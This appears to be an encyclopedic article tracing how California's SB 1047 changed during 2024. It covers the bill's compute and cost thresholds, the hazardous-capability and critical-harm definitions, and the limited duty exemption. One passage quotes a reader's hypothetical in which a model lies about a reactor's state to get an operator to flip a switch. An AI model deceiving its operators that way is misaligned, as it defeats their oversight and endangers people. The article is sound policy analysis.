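# California's SB 1047: from hazardous capability to compute and cost thresholds

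## The bill and its amendments in 2024

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest artificial intelligence models. Its full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act; "frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The legislature amended the bill ten times before passing it at the end of August, and several amendments changed which models it covered and what their developers would have to do. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

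Wiener meant the bill to prevent catastrophes, and its opening findings raised the possibility that future AI would help people create biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, or weapons for cyberattack. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised the main duties in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), prepared for a hearing on 2 April. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, keep the ability to shut it down, write and follow a safety and security protocol, and test the model after training. The developer could not release the model while an unreasonable risk of grave harm remained. Operators of large computing clusters had to check each customer's identity and whether the customer meant to use a model the bill regulated. The bill also protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

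The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill, which in California means that they promoted it from outside the legislature. The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Wiener had already put forward an "intent bill" on AI safety, SB 294, in September 2023, according to Kris Yotam's wiki.

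The state Attorney General would have enforced the bill by suing developers in civil court. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) put the maximum penalty in the final version at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for any later one. That version covered newly trained models only if the computing power to train them cost more than $100 million, so the maximum for a first violation involving such a model would have been above $10 million. Earlier versions would also have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office to receive developers' certifications and issue guidance, but Wiener removed the office from the bill in August.

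### Technical terms

The AI models at issue consist largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In training, a computer sets these weights by running the model on a very large body of data and adjusting them little by little to improve the outputs. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, usually far less of it, to give the model a speciality or change its behaviour. The bill also used a broader term, post-training modification, for any change to a finished model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, giving the model access to tools and removing its safeguards.

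Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The bill counted "integer or floating-point operations", meaning calculations on whole numbers or decimals, and set its threshold at 10^26. The smallest machine that met the bill's definition of a computing cluster had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. Real training runs take longer because they don't reach the theoretical maximum.

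A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then download, run and fine-tune the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The bill used the term "open-source" for a model that people may freely obtain, modify and redistribute.

### The coverage test and the hazard test

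SB 1047 contained two tests. The coverage test decided whether a model was a "covered model" and therefore fell under the bill. The hazard test decided whether a covered model could cause, or be used to cause, one of a short list of grave harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the tests as separate mechanisms for aiming the bill at models that could do massive harm.

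Until 20 June, the hazard test depended on a defined term, "hazardous capability". A developer who could show that a covered model lacked it was exempt from most of the bill's duties for that model.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) used a compute threshold from its first version, rather than switching to one from dangerous capability in June. The bill Wiener introduced on 7 February defined a covered model by training compute "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Hazardous capability never decided coverage, because the bill defined the term as "the capability of a covered model" to enable the listed harms. It could therefore apply only to a model that had already met the coverage test. A small model trained on data about pathogens might have been dangerous without having a hazardous capability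 as the bill defined it.

One part of the early coverage test, the benchmark-equivalence clause, did depend on performance. It also covered a model if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. For example, the clause would have covered a 2026 model that matched that performance with a fifth of the compute because of better training methods. However, the benchmarks measured general performance, so a high score brought a model under the bill without showing whether it was dangerous.

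After 20 June the bill still had a hazard test, but passing it no longer exempted a developer from the other duties, including the protocol, the shutdown capability and the audits. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the final text sent to Newsom, required a developer to assess before release whether a covered model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", the bill's term since February for the harms it listed. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model. Under the May text, the developer of a very large but harmless model could have avoided most of the other duties by certifying that the model was harmless.

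### The versions

LegiScan, a service that tracks legislation, lists twelve versions of SB 1047, including the one Wiener introduced and the final one. The versions of 30 April and 16 May did not change either test from the 16 April version. The table shows the other ten.

| Version (2024) | Coverage test | Hazard test |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February (introduced) | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or similar performance on benchmarks, or similar general capability despite a low score on one benchmark | Hazardous capability; the developer must determine before training whether it can make a "positive safety determination" |
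| 20 March | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or enough compute to match the expected performance of a 10^26 model of 2024 | Hazardous capability, as in February |
| 8 April | The words "in 2024" disappear from the 10^26 criterion and stay in the benchmark-equivalence clause | Hazardous capability, as in February |
| 16 April | No change | The positive safety determination becomes the "limited duty exemption", which a developer "may" claim |
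| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million; the benchmark-equivalence clause goes | For the exemption, the developer must "provide reasonable assurance" that the model has no hazardous capability |
| 20 June | New second route: fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations | The exemption goes; duties now refer to the risk of critical harm |
| 3 July | 10^26 operations and $100 million, as in June | Critical harm remains the standard |
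| 19 August | A fine-tuned model must also cost more than $10 million in computing power to fine-tune | "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance" |
| 22 August | Final wording | Final wording of critical harm |
| 3 September (enrolled) | Same as 22 August | Same as 22 August |

The March and April amendments partly fixed drafting problems. The February benchmark clause had left the meaning of "similar performance" to industry best practice and standard-setting bodies, with no fixed point of comparison. The March text defined it by reference to the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Read literally, however, the main criterion still covered only models trained in 2024, so a model trained with the same compute a year later could qualify only through the benchmark clause. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained in a footnote that "in 2024" was left over from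 earlier drafting and that Wiener had agreed to remove it. The California Legislature's text of 8 April shows the deletion.

Earlier versions of the bill stated that a developer "shall" determine, before training, whether it could make a positive safety determination. The California Legislature's text of 16 April, which introduced the new name, stated that a developer "may" determine whether the model qualified for the exemption. A developer could now skip this step, but would then be subject to the full duties. The bill still contained both the exemption and the benchmark-equivalence clause when the Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1.

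Under the amendments of 5 June, the bill covered a model only if it passed two thresholds, 10^26 operations and a cost of $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. The dollar figure would rise with inflation from 2026. The definition no longer included any measure of performance. MultiState, in *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, interpreted the change as clarifying that the bill would not apply to smaller models. The California Legislature's text of 5 June also set the bill's first numerical threshold for fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original no longer counted as a derivative of it. The hazard test stayed, but the standard of proof for the exemption became "reasonable assurance", a phrase already used in the clause on the safety and security protocol since February. A new definition added that the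 phrase did not mean full or practical certainty.

For fifteen days the bill combined the new coverage test with the old exemption. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on 18 June. Its amendments, printed on 20 June, removed the exemption and tied the duties to critical harm. The committee described the bill as aimed at models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Its amendments replaced the 25 percent rule with a fixed figure of 3×10^25 operations, which is 30 percent of 10^26. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with that much compute would have made a new covered model and become its developer. The amendments also allowed the Frontier Model Division to reset both compute figures from 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million figure.

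Foley & Lardner (2024) and Orrick (2024), two law firms that summarised the bill in July, give the same two thresholds for newly trained models, so the July amendments did not change that part of the coverage test.

Wiener announced the last substantial changes on 15 August, and they appeared in print on 19 August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by Nathan Calvin for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, describes them. The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning was meant to protect people who build on open-weight models, and no agency could alter it. Developers were now held to "reasonable care", the ordinary negligence standard of what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and gave the power to reset the compute thresholds to the Government Operations Agency, an existing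 state agency. They also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

The California Legislature's comparison of the bill's last two versions shows that the definitions of covered model and critical harm did not change after 22 August. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day, according to Tech Policy Press. The version the Senate had passed 32 to 1 in May had a different coverage test and an exemption that was later removed. Governor Newsom received the final bill on 9 September and later vetoed it, returning it to the Senate. In the veto he acknowledged the risks of frontier models, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in a later analysis. The legislature did not override the veto.

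## Hazardous capability, and critical harm which replaced it

The definition of hazardous capability did not change from February until 5 June. In the bill as introduced, the term meant "the capability of a covered model to be used to enable" any of four kinds of harm, if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". A second paragraph extended the term to abilities that would appear only after outside experts modified the model. A developer applying the definition had to judge how large a harm the model could contribute to, how much it would contribute, and what it could do after others modified it.

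The definition did not take probability into account. A model that could guide someone through building a nerve-agent weapon had a hazardous capability even if nobody was likely to try. Likelihood mattered only later, when the developer of such a model had to decide whether an "unreasonable risk" of harm remained.

### The listed harms

The weapons category covered making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that resulted in mass casualties. The cyberattack category covered at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure, whether in one incident or several related ones. Critical infrastructure meant assets, systems and networks whose loss would debilitate security, public health or safety in California. The autonomous-crime category covered at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously, through conduct that would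 violate the state's Penal Code if a human did it. A catch-all category covered other threats to public safety and security "of comparable severity".

Neither the February text nor the final one specified a number for "mass casualties", so a developer would have had to guess whether fifty deaths were enough. The catch-all was even vaguer, but it filled a gap. Wiener's original cyberattack category excluded an attack that disabled hospital equipment and killed several hundred people if it did less than $500 million of damage, but the catch-all would probably have covered it.

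The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, supported the bill but objected to the $500 million figure. Its argument appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024). The institute called the figure "remarkably high" and expected developers to find it extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing. It argued that a model that could help attack critical infrastructure needed proper assessment and safeguards whether or not the damage would verifiably exceed $500 million. It also pointed out that the bill inconsistently counted property damage for cyberattacks and autonomous crime but counted a weapon only if it caused mass casualties. A radiological device that made a port unusable without killing many people would have fallen outside the weapons category. The institute recommended removing the figure from both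 categories that used it and adding property damage to the weapons category.

The practical part of this objection has some merit. A tester might show that a model can break into a simulated power company, but the cost of a real attack would depend on the target, the length of the outage and how the defenders responded. But removing the figure altogether would have changed the kind of law Wiener was proposing. The Penal Code covers vandalism and petty theft as well as murder, so without a minimum the autonomous-crime category would have included trivial offences. The comparison clause wouldn't have excluded all of them, because a capable model makes many small crimes easier too. The Senate Judiciary Committee stressed the scale of the listed harms in explaining the bill's purpose. A lower minimum, such as $50 million, would have addressed part of the institute's concern while still excluding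 minor crime.

*Thoughts on SB 1047* made the opposite criticism, that the bar was somewhat too low. It argued that AI regulation should deal mostly with extremely large harms, such as more than 100 million deaths or a takeover by AI. In the higher bar it drafted, a model would have a hazardous capability if there was more than a 10 percent chance that it met any one of five conditions. These included making competent cyber-offence teams more than twice as fast, and allowing fewer than 20 committed and moderately competent people to kill over a million people in a single incident. The essay objected to the lower bar because the bill in effect prohibited publishing the weights of any model with a hazardous capability, which might be a mistake while the danger was still modest. But it conceded that models able to do $500 million of damage in one incident might come very soon before models able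 to double a competent country's capacity for cyberattack, in which case the exact figure would matter less.

The bill's text of 5 June kept the $500 million damage threshold, indexed it to inflation from 2026 and limited the catch-all to "grave" threats. It also rewrote the autonomous-crime category. Most serious crimes require a mental state such as intent, and a court might well have found that a model had none. The new wording therefore compared the model with a human who had "the necessary mental state", and required bodily harm, theft or damage to property.

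In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regarded the mental-state wording as a technical fix. A reader commented that it might make the bill much broader, because a huge range of ordinary acts become crimes when done with criminal intent. Giving someone basic information is usually lawful, but giving it to help with a crime may not be. The word "autonomously" could have excluded a model that only answers questions, but the same reader noted that such a narrow reading might also have excluded a model that lied about the state of a reactor to get a human operator to flip a switch.

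### The comparison clause and its baseline

The comparison clause counted a capability as hazardous only if the model made the harm easier to cause. Without it, the list of harms would have covered far too much, because chemistry textbooks, search engines and ordinary programming tools can all help someone build a weapon or attack a network. A developer had to compare how difficult the harm would be with and without the model, and the answer depended on the baseline, meaning the other resources an attacker would have.

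The clause did not specify how skilled a user the developer should assume for that baseline. A model might save a trained virologist a few weeks but allow a person with no training to succeed where they would otherwise fail. The clause also gave no figure for "significantly".

The wording was more definite about AI assistance. Until June, the baseline was a world without access to a covered model. An attacker in that world could search the internet, hire experts and use any AI model too weak to meet the coverage test. The benchmark-equivalence clause kept this baseline almost fixed, because it excluded cheaper models once they performed well enough to be covered. A developer in 2030 would still have compared a new model with roughly the AI assistance available in 2024.

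Mowshowitz thought this comparison could have become absurd. By 2030, most offices might depend on covered models for writing, programming and research. A person without any of them would find almost any large project harder, including a harmful one. A new model could then have counted as having a hazardous capability merely because it gave the kind of general help everyone already had.

The 5 June text changed the baseline by requiring the developer to consider how difficult the harm would be without "a covered model that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". Only a model without a hazardous capability could qualify, so the comparison now assumed that the attacker could use any covered model that did. Mowshowitz, who credited Charles Foster with pointing out this effect, welcomed the change and described the new baseline as anything short of the state of the art. Strictly, however,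 the exemption depended on how dangerous a model was, so even the most advanced model in the world would have been part of the baseline if it qualified.

Suppose an attack takes 100 weeks to prepare without a covered model, and four successive models each cut the time by a fifth, to 80, 64, 51 and 41 weeks. Suppose also that "significantly more difficult" means taking at least twice as long. Under the February wording, the fourth model has a hazardous capability because it reduces the time from 100 weeks to 41. Under the June wording, if the first three models qualify for exemptions, the comparison for the fourth starts at 51 weeks, and its saving of ten weeks falls well short of the standard. Successive models could therefore have made the attack far easier without any one of them meeting the standard.

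The new baseline could also rise because the same amendments deleted the benchmark-equivalence clause. Models below the compute and cost thresholds, all of which belonged to the baseline, could now keep improving without becoming covered models. The wording was circular as well, because whether a model had a hazardous capability now depended on which other models qualified for the exemption, and that depended on whether those models had a hazardous capability. A developer could have avoided this problem by assessing models in order of release, starting with those the bill did not cover, but the text contained no such instruction.

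Neither baseline included dangerous covered models, so developers could not use one dangerous release to excuse later ones. If one company released a model that could help people make a pathogen, a rival with an equally dangerous model could not argue that its own model added nothing, because the first model didn't qualify for an exemption and was therefore left out of the comparison.

*Thoughts on SB 1047*, written before the June amendments, called a change of baseline a reasonable but relatively unimportant improvement, because covered models were not very capable. That was a fair view of the first models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the choice of baseline would have mattered more after several generations of covered models.

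### Hard cases

The best-known hard case comes from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for the 18 June hearing. The committee imagined an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The committee reasoned that the bill might not cover the robot because the model's creator could just as easily have picked up a knife, so the harm would not have been significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model.

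The example is imperfect, since one robot with a knife would be unlikely to cause $500 million of damage. At the scale the bill required, the comparison might also have given a different result, because a thousand robots running the same model could stab people in a thousand places at once, which one person cannot do. But the committee had found a real defect in the comparison clause. The clause suited misuse, where a person already wants to cause harm and the model makes it easier. When a model acts on its own, there may be no such person, so a harm that a human could easily commit might still never have happened without the model.

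According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Wiener and the bill's sponsors intended the clause to exclude information that a model could provide but that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The clause did this well. It depended on how difficult the harm was to cause, not on whether the information was secret. Repeating a recipe from the first page of search results made the harm almost no easier to cause, but a model that assembled a working method from forty scattered research papers might have made it much easier, even though every paper was public.

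A model can also be harmless when its developer finishes it and dangerous after someone else modifies it. The bill counted a capability even if it would appear only after fine-tuning and post-training modifications by "third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities". These experts would in effect be testing what a determined attacker could achieve. The modifications included removing safeguards, so a developer couldn't show that a model lacked a hazardous capability just by training it to refuse questions about nerve agents. This standard was realistic for open-weight models, but it applied equally to models that customers could use only through the developer's servers, whose weights an attacker would usually have to steal first.

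It was unclear how much the experts could modify a model. *Thoughts on SB 1047* asks whether training a model for ten times as long would count as modification. It suggests a limit of 25 percent additional compute and cost, perhaps along with a limit to methods that researchers would develop within the next two years. The legislature adopted a 25 percent rule for derivative models on 5 June, but that rule did not limit what the experts could do.

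A small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited leaked and possibly unreliable specifications for OpenAI's GPT-4, which put its training data at 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. According to OpenAI's guidance, a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens. That is one part in 65 million of the original training data. A change in behaviour is not necessarily a new dangerous ability, but the committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against fine-tuning with almost a third of the original compute.

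The comparison clause also applied to modified models. If experts could make a covered model dangerous by training it on virology data, the developer could still compare the result with what the same experts would achieve by training a smaller model, one the bill did not cover, on the same data. If the smaller model would do nearly as well, the covered model had added little to what the experts could do without it.

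### The change of 20 June

"Critical harm" had been in the bill since February, but its definition merely referred to the harms listed under "hazardous capability", which itself meant little more than the capability to enable one of those harms. The definitions were not circular at this point, because the list could stand by itself, but a second term added little. The Assembly committee objected that the bill alternated between two terms for the same dangers, and its amendments moved the list to critical harm and deleted hazardous capability. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) gives the committee's vote on 18 June as 8 to 0.

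The legislature revised the list again before passing the bill. The table compares the original list, the committee's version and the final text.

| Category | 7 February | 20 June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon causing mass casualties | No change | No change |
| Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | $500 million of damage | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | As in June, but the model must conduct the attack or give "precise instructions" for it |
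| Autonomous crime | $500 million of damage through any conduct that would violate the Penal Code | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage through what would be a serious or violent felony | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage by a model acting with limited human oversight, through what would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or through soliciting or aiding one |
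| Catch-all | Other threats of comparable severity | Other grave harms of comparable severity | No change from June |

With mass casualties added, the cyberattack category covered the attack on hospitals, which earlier could have counted only under the catch-all. The Future of Life Institute did not get the changes it had asked for, since the $500 million threshold stayed and the weapons category still did not count property damage from a weapon.

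The committee's new wording also made the duties clearly apply to a model that did harm by itself. Hazardous capability had been a capability "to be used to enable" harm, which implies a user, and the developer's duty before release had likewise concerned the risk that "an individual" might use the capability. Critical harm was harm "caused or enabled by" a covered model or a derivative of one. With the comparison clause also removed, the bill covered the stabbing robot if it did enough damage to meet the definition of critical harm.

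The committee replaced the comparison clause with a narrower exception. Critical harm would not include harm from information that a covered model produced "if the information is otherwise publicly accessible". The committee called this solution imperfect for two reasons. Advanced AI would in effect get some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that generally shields them from liability for what their users post. The exception also did not account for information that was online only because another advanced AI had produced it. If one model had published a dangerous method, harm from later models repeating it would not have counted as critical harm.

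The new exception was narrower than the old clause because it applied only to information, but it was broader in how it treated information. It applied to any information that was publicly accessible, regardless of how hard it was to find, understand and combine. Read literally, it excluded a model that assembled a weapon from forty public papers. The August amendments addressed this problem, and the final text required the information to be "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". Calvin explained that an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers to make and release a bioweapon would therefore count as a critical harm.

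The final text also required that the ordinary person could get the information from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. This only partly answered the committee's point about other AI systems. A web page that reproduces a covered model's output is arguably a different source, and the clause did not exclude information from models too small for the bill to cover. SB 53, a 2025 California bill, went further on the second point by requiring a source "other than a foundation model", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

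By August the bill used the phrase "caused or materially enabled". Calvin illustrated "materially" with a criminal who modifies a safe covered model to make it dangerous. In this example, if the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, and access to the developer's model did not help, the developer had not materially enabled the harm. The final text similarly excluded harm done by other software if the covered model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to do it. It also excluded harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled.

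The bill therefore still involved comparing the world with and without the model, even after the comparison clause was deleted. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August version, describes critical harm as including "only marginal risks". It adds that judges would often look for a "but-for cause", meaning they would ask whether the harm would have happened without the developer's act.

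The two comparisons could give different answers. Suppose a group would have needed five years to build a weapon without a model but builds it in one year with the model's help. Under the February definition, four extra years of work would very likely have counted as making the harm significantly more difficult. Under a strict but-for test, the developer could have replied that the group would have succeeded anyway. A court might still have decided that the model had materially enabled the attack, but the bill neither defined "materially" nor gave a baseline for this question. The developer could perhaps have argued that a rival's dangerous model would have served the attacker just as well, which both versions of the old clause had ruled out as an argument.

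The rule about modified models moved from the definition to the developer's duties. A developer's testing procedure had to assess the risks from post-training modifications and from derivatives of the model, including copies that others had fine-tuned below the threshold for a new covered model. The bill no longer required the developer to consider how experts might try to elicit the model's most harmful behavior, although a careful developer would probably still have hired experts to test for it.

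Safeguards became more important in the final text. Under the February text, a model with excellent safeguards still had a hazardous capability if experts could remove them, and the safeguards mattered only later, in deciding whether the model was too risky to release. Under the final text, tests had to evaluate whether a model posed an unreasonable risk, taking safeguards into account "as appropriate". Developers still had to assess a model's capabilities before release, but a finding that it could cause a critical harm no longer put it in a separate legal class.

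## The positive safety determination and the limited duty exemption

Until 20 June 2024, a developer could avoid most of SB 1047's duties for a covered model by finding that the model had no hazardous capability. The bill first called this finding a positive safety determination, and from 16 April called it a limited duty exemption. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 16 April, required the developer to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and for post-training modifications. A model that could help someone with most of the work of making a biological weapon would therefore not have qualified for the exemption, even if it couldn't help them finish.

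The developer made the determination itself, certified it to the Frontier Model Division, and could rely on it without a reply or approval from any state office. It could make the determination before training, by comparing the planned model with an existing one, or after training, by testing the finished model.

### Exemption by comparison, before training

Suppose a company planned to train a model with 2×10^26 operations, enough to make it a covered model. The company could not yet test the model, but the April text let it claim the exemption based on a prediction. The company had to expect the model to score lower than some existing model on all the relevant benchmarks and to have no greater general capability. The existing model had to be either a covered model that already had an exemption or a non-covered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities".

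The relevant benchmarks were the ones in the coverage test, meaning those commonly used to measure the general performance of leading models. The text did not list them. The company had to expect its new model to score lower than the existing model on every one. If the existing model scored 90, 85 and 80 on three benchmarks and the company expected the new one to score 86, 80 and 81, the new model did not qualify for the exemption because it was expected to score one point higher on the third.

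Such forecasts are also hard to make. Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a model's average performance depends predictably on its training compute, but that its performance on an individual task is less predictable. A company could often have been confident that its model would be weaker overall, but seldom as confident that it would be weaker on every benchmark.

The California Legislature's text of 5 June would have required the Frontier Model Division to issue guidance on the benchmarks for this comparison by 1 July 2026. But that day's amendments also deleted the benchmark-equivalence clause, the only part of the coverage test that mentioned benchmarks, even though the comparison rule still referred to the coverage test for its benchmarks. Until the exemption was removed fifteen days later, the bill would have required developers to predict lower scores on benchmarks it no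 longer described.

This way of claiming the exemption would have helped companies behind the frontier. Once a leading developer had tested its model and claimed an exemption, they could have relied on that result to train weaker models without a safety protocol. The leading developer would have had to test its own model because it had no stronger one to compare it with. If a second company relied on the leader's exemption and a third relied on the second's, all three exemptions would have depended on the same tests. The bill had no rule for what would happen to the later exemptions if those tests turned out to be wrong.

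Developers could have relied less often on a comparison with a model outside the bill, because a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would usually outperform one that the bill did not cover. The comparison might have worked for a very large model trained on narrow data. The wording was also defective, because the bill defined hazardous capabilities as something only a covered model could have, so every model outside the bill lacked them by definition. A court would probably have considered whether the comparison model could help cause the listed harms, since the word "manifestly" would otherwise have been meaningless.

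A more serious gap was that the comparison measured general ability. A model trained mostly on biological data could do badly on general benchmarks and still be very useful for making a pathogen, so its developer might have satisfied the comparison rule without examining that danger. The only protection against this was a separate rule, described below, that an unreasonable exemption did not count.

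For the comparison, the company also had to incorporate all applicable "covered guidance". In the March version, this included guidance from the state and the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), industry best practices, practices recognised by academic or nonprofit experts, and the standards of standard-setting organisations. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could tell what would qualify as a best practice or a standard-setting organisation. It wanted California to wait until the federal AI Safety Institute had finished its work. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Wiener had deliberately left the definition open because the field would keep changing. Even so, the amendments of 16 April removed the practices recognised by academic or nonprofit experts and the standards of standard-setting organisations,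 and limited the rest to guidance on models that might have hazardous capabilities.

### Training and testing without an exemption

A company that could not claim the exemption in advance could still train its model, but first it had to put safeguards in place. It had to protect the weights against theft, including by skilled and well-funded attackers, and be able to shut the model down. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, send a copy to the Frontier Model Division, make senior staff responsible for carrying it out, and review it every year.

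Under the April text, the protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the company would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm if it did. The second option made the duty workable, because a company can decide where to store the weights, who may use the model and what tests to run before release, even though it cannot know before training everything the model will be able to do.

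The protocol also had to specify which tests and results would be good enough for an exemption. It had to describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and explain how they accounted for fine-tuning by experts and for the margin of safety. From 16 April it also had to address the possibility that someone would use the model to modify models or to create another covered model. Because the company had to set its pass mark before training, lowering it after seeing the results would have been harder. The next section discusses whether good enough tests existed in 2024.

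The bill also barred the company from starting training if there remained an "unreasonable risk" that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. This was the only clause on developers' duties that could stop a training run from starting.

When training ended, the company had to test the model, whether or not it wanted an exemption. If the results met the standard in its protocol, it could claim the exemption, and most of the duties ended. If they did not, the safeguards had to stay, and the company had further duties before release:

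- It had to take reasonable measures to stop people from using the model's hazardous capabilities, or a derivative of the model, to cause a critical harm.
- It had to make the model's actions traceable to the model and to the responsible user, as far as was reasonably possible.
- It had to set reasonable requirements for anyone building derivatives.

Failing the tests did not in itself prevent release, as the Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out. The company could release a model with a hazardous capability if its safeguards were good enough that no unreasonable risk remained. This might have been achievable for a model that customers could use only through the company's servers, but it would have been much harder for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards.

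The company also had to send the Frontier Model Division an annual certification signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The certification had to describe the hazardous capabilities that the model had or might have, the results of the tests, and the risk that the protocol would be insufficient.

An exemption freed a model from almost all of the bill's downstream requirements, though the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later described it as freeing the model from all of them. The developer of an exempt model still had to publish its prices if it sold access to the model, and to report some safety incidents within 72 hours. But under the April text, the theft of a model's weights counted as a safety incident only if the model had no exemption. The developer of an exempt model would therefore not have had to report a theft, even though a thief could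 keep and modify the weights for years.

### Perjury, honest mistakes and unreasonable exemptions

A developer that claimed the exemption had to certify its reasons "under penalty of perjury". If the claim depended on tests of the finished model, the certification had to include the method and results. Perjury generally requires a knowingly false statement, so an executive would not have committed a crime by being wrong about a model. The penalty was aimed at people who lied about what the tests had found.

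The bill's text of 8 April required certification under penalty of perjury only when a developer claimed the exemption before training. Claims made after testing and yearly reports from developers without an exemption needed an ordinary certification. The Senate Judiciary Committee had suggested that Wiener make the procedures consistent, and the amendments of 16 April extended the penalty of perjury to all three certifications.

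A company might claim the exemption before training because it expected a weak model, then find that the model was stronger than predicted. The April text treated the company as having complied if it had made the error in good faith, reported it within 30 days of completing the training and stopped operating the model until it met the full duties. An exempt company did not have to test its finished model, but the 30-day deadline gave it a strong reason to do so quickly.

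The rule for honest mistakes applied only to claims made before training. If a company claimed an exemption after testing a finished model and was wrong, the outcome depended on whether the exemption was "unreasonable". An exemption was unreasonable if the company reached an inaccurate result because it failed to consider weaknesses in its testing or reasonably foreseeable risks. A company that relied on an unreasonable exemption still owed all the duties, so it had been breaking the law since it stopped following them.

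Under the April text, a risk or weakness was "reasonably foreseeable" if another developer of a comparable model had identified it by the time the company released its own. The same applied if NIST, the Frontier Model Division, or an independent standard-setting or testing organisation cited by either of them had identified it. Suppose a company tested a model's knowledge of chemistry without giving it access to the internet or to laboratory software. If a rival had already found that such tools made a similar model much more dangerous, and the company ignored this and wrongly claimed an exemption, the exemption would have been unreasonable.

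One defect of this definition was that it did not require the other developer to have published its finding, so a company could have been at fault for missing a weakness that a rival had discovered and kept secret. The April text would have reduced this problem by creating confidential forums for developers to share their methods of managing risk, but by 5 June the forums were no longer in the bill.

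The definition also disregarded anything learned after release. If researchers found a new way to make the model dangerous six months later, that did not make the exemption unreasonable, and the text contained no procedure for withdrawing it. This was fair to developers, who cannot foresee every discovery, but it meant that a model could have kept its exemption even after people knew it could help cause mass casualties.

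### The changes of 16 April and 5 June

The change from "shall determine whether" to "may determine whether" on 16 April let a developer adopt the safeguards without first considering whether its model qualified for an exemption. Until then, a developer willing to follow all the duties would still have broken the rule by skipping that step. The new name, "limited duty exemption", was also more accurate because it described the legal effect. "Positive safety determination" suggested that the developer had found the model safe in every respect, but the finding concerned only the listed harms.

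The amendments of 5 June changed the standard of proof. Under the older wording, a developer had to rule out the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability or "may come close" to having one, so an opponent could have argued that any plausible account of a dangerous use defeated the developer's claim. Under the new wording, the developer had to provide reasonable assurance, which meant less than full or practical certainty, that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one.

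Neither version set a numerical limit on the risk. Suppose that after thorough testing a group of experts still saw a 2 percent chance that a model could help someone make a nerve agent. Under the April version, the Attorney General could have argued that this was a possibility the developer had not excluded. Under the June version, the developer would have had a good reply, because the bill did not require certainty and a 98 percent probability that the model could not help is well short of that. A court might still have decided that 2 percent was too much with thousands of lives at stake.

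The text of 5 June also required less of the protocol than the April text. Its safeguards had to be sufficient only to prevent an "unreasonable risk" of critical harms, rather than the harms themselves. Between 16 April and the June amendments, however, the procedure had become stricter in one respect. A developer that tested a finished model now had to certify its basis for deciding whether the exemption applied, along with the test results. The April text had required this certification only from developers that claimed the exemption.

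### The catch-22 argument

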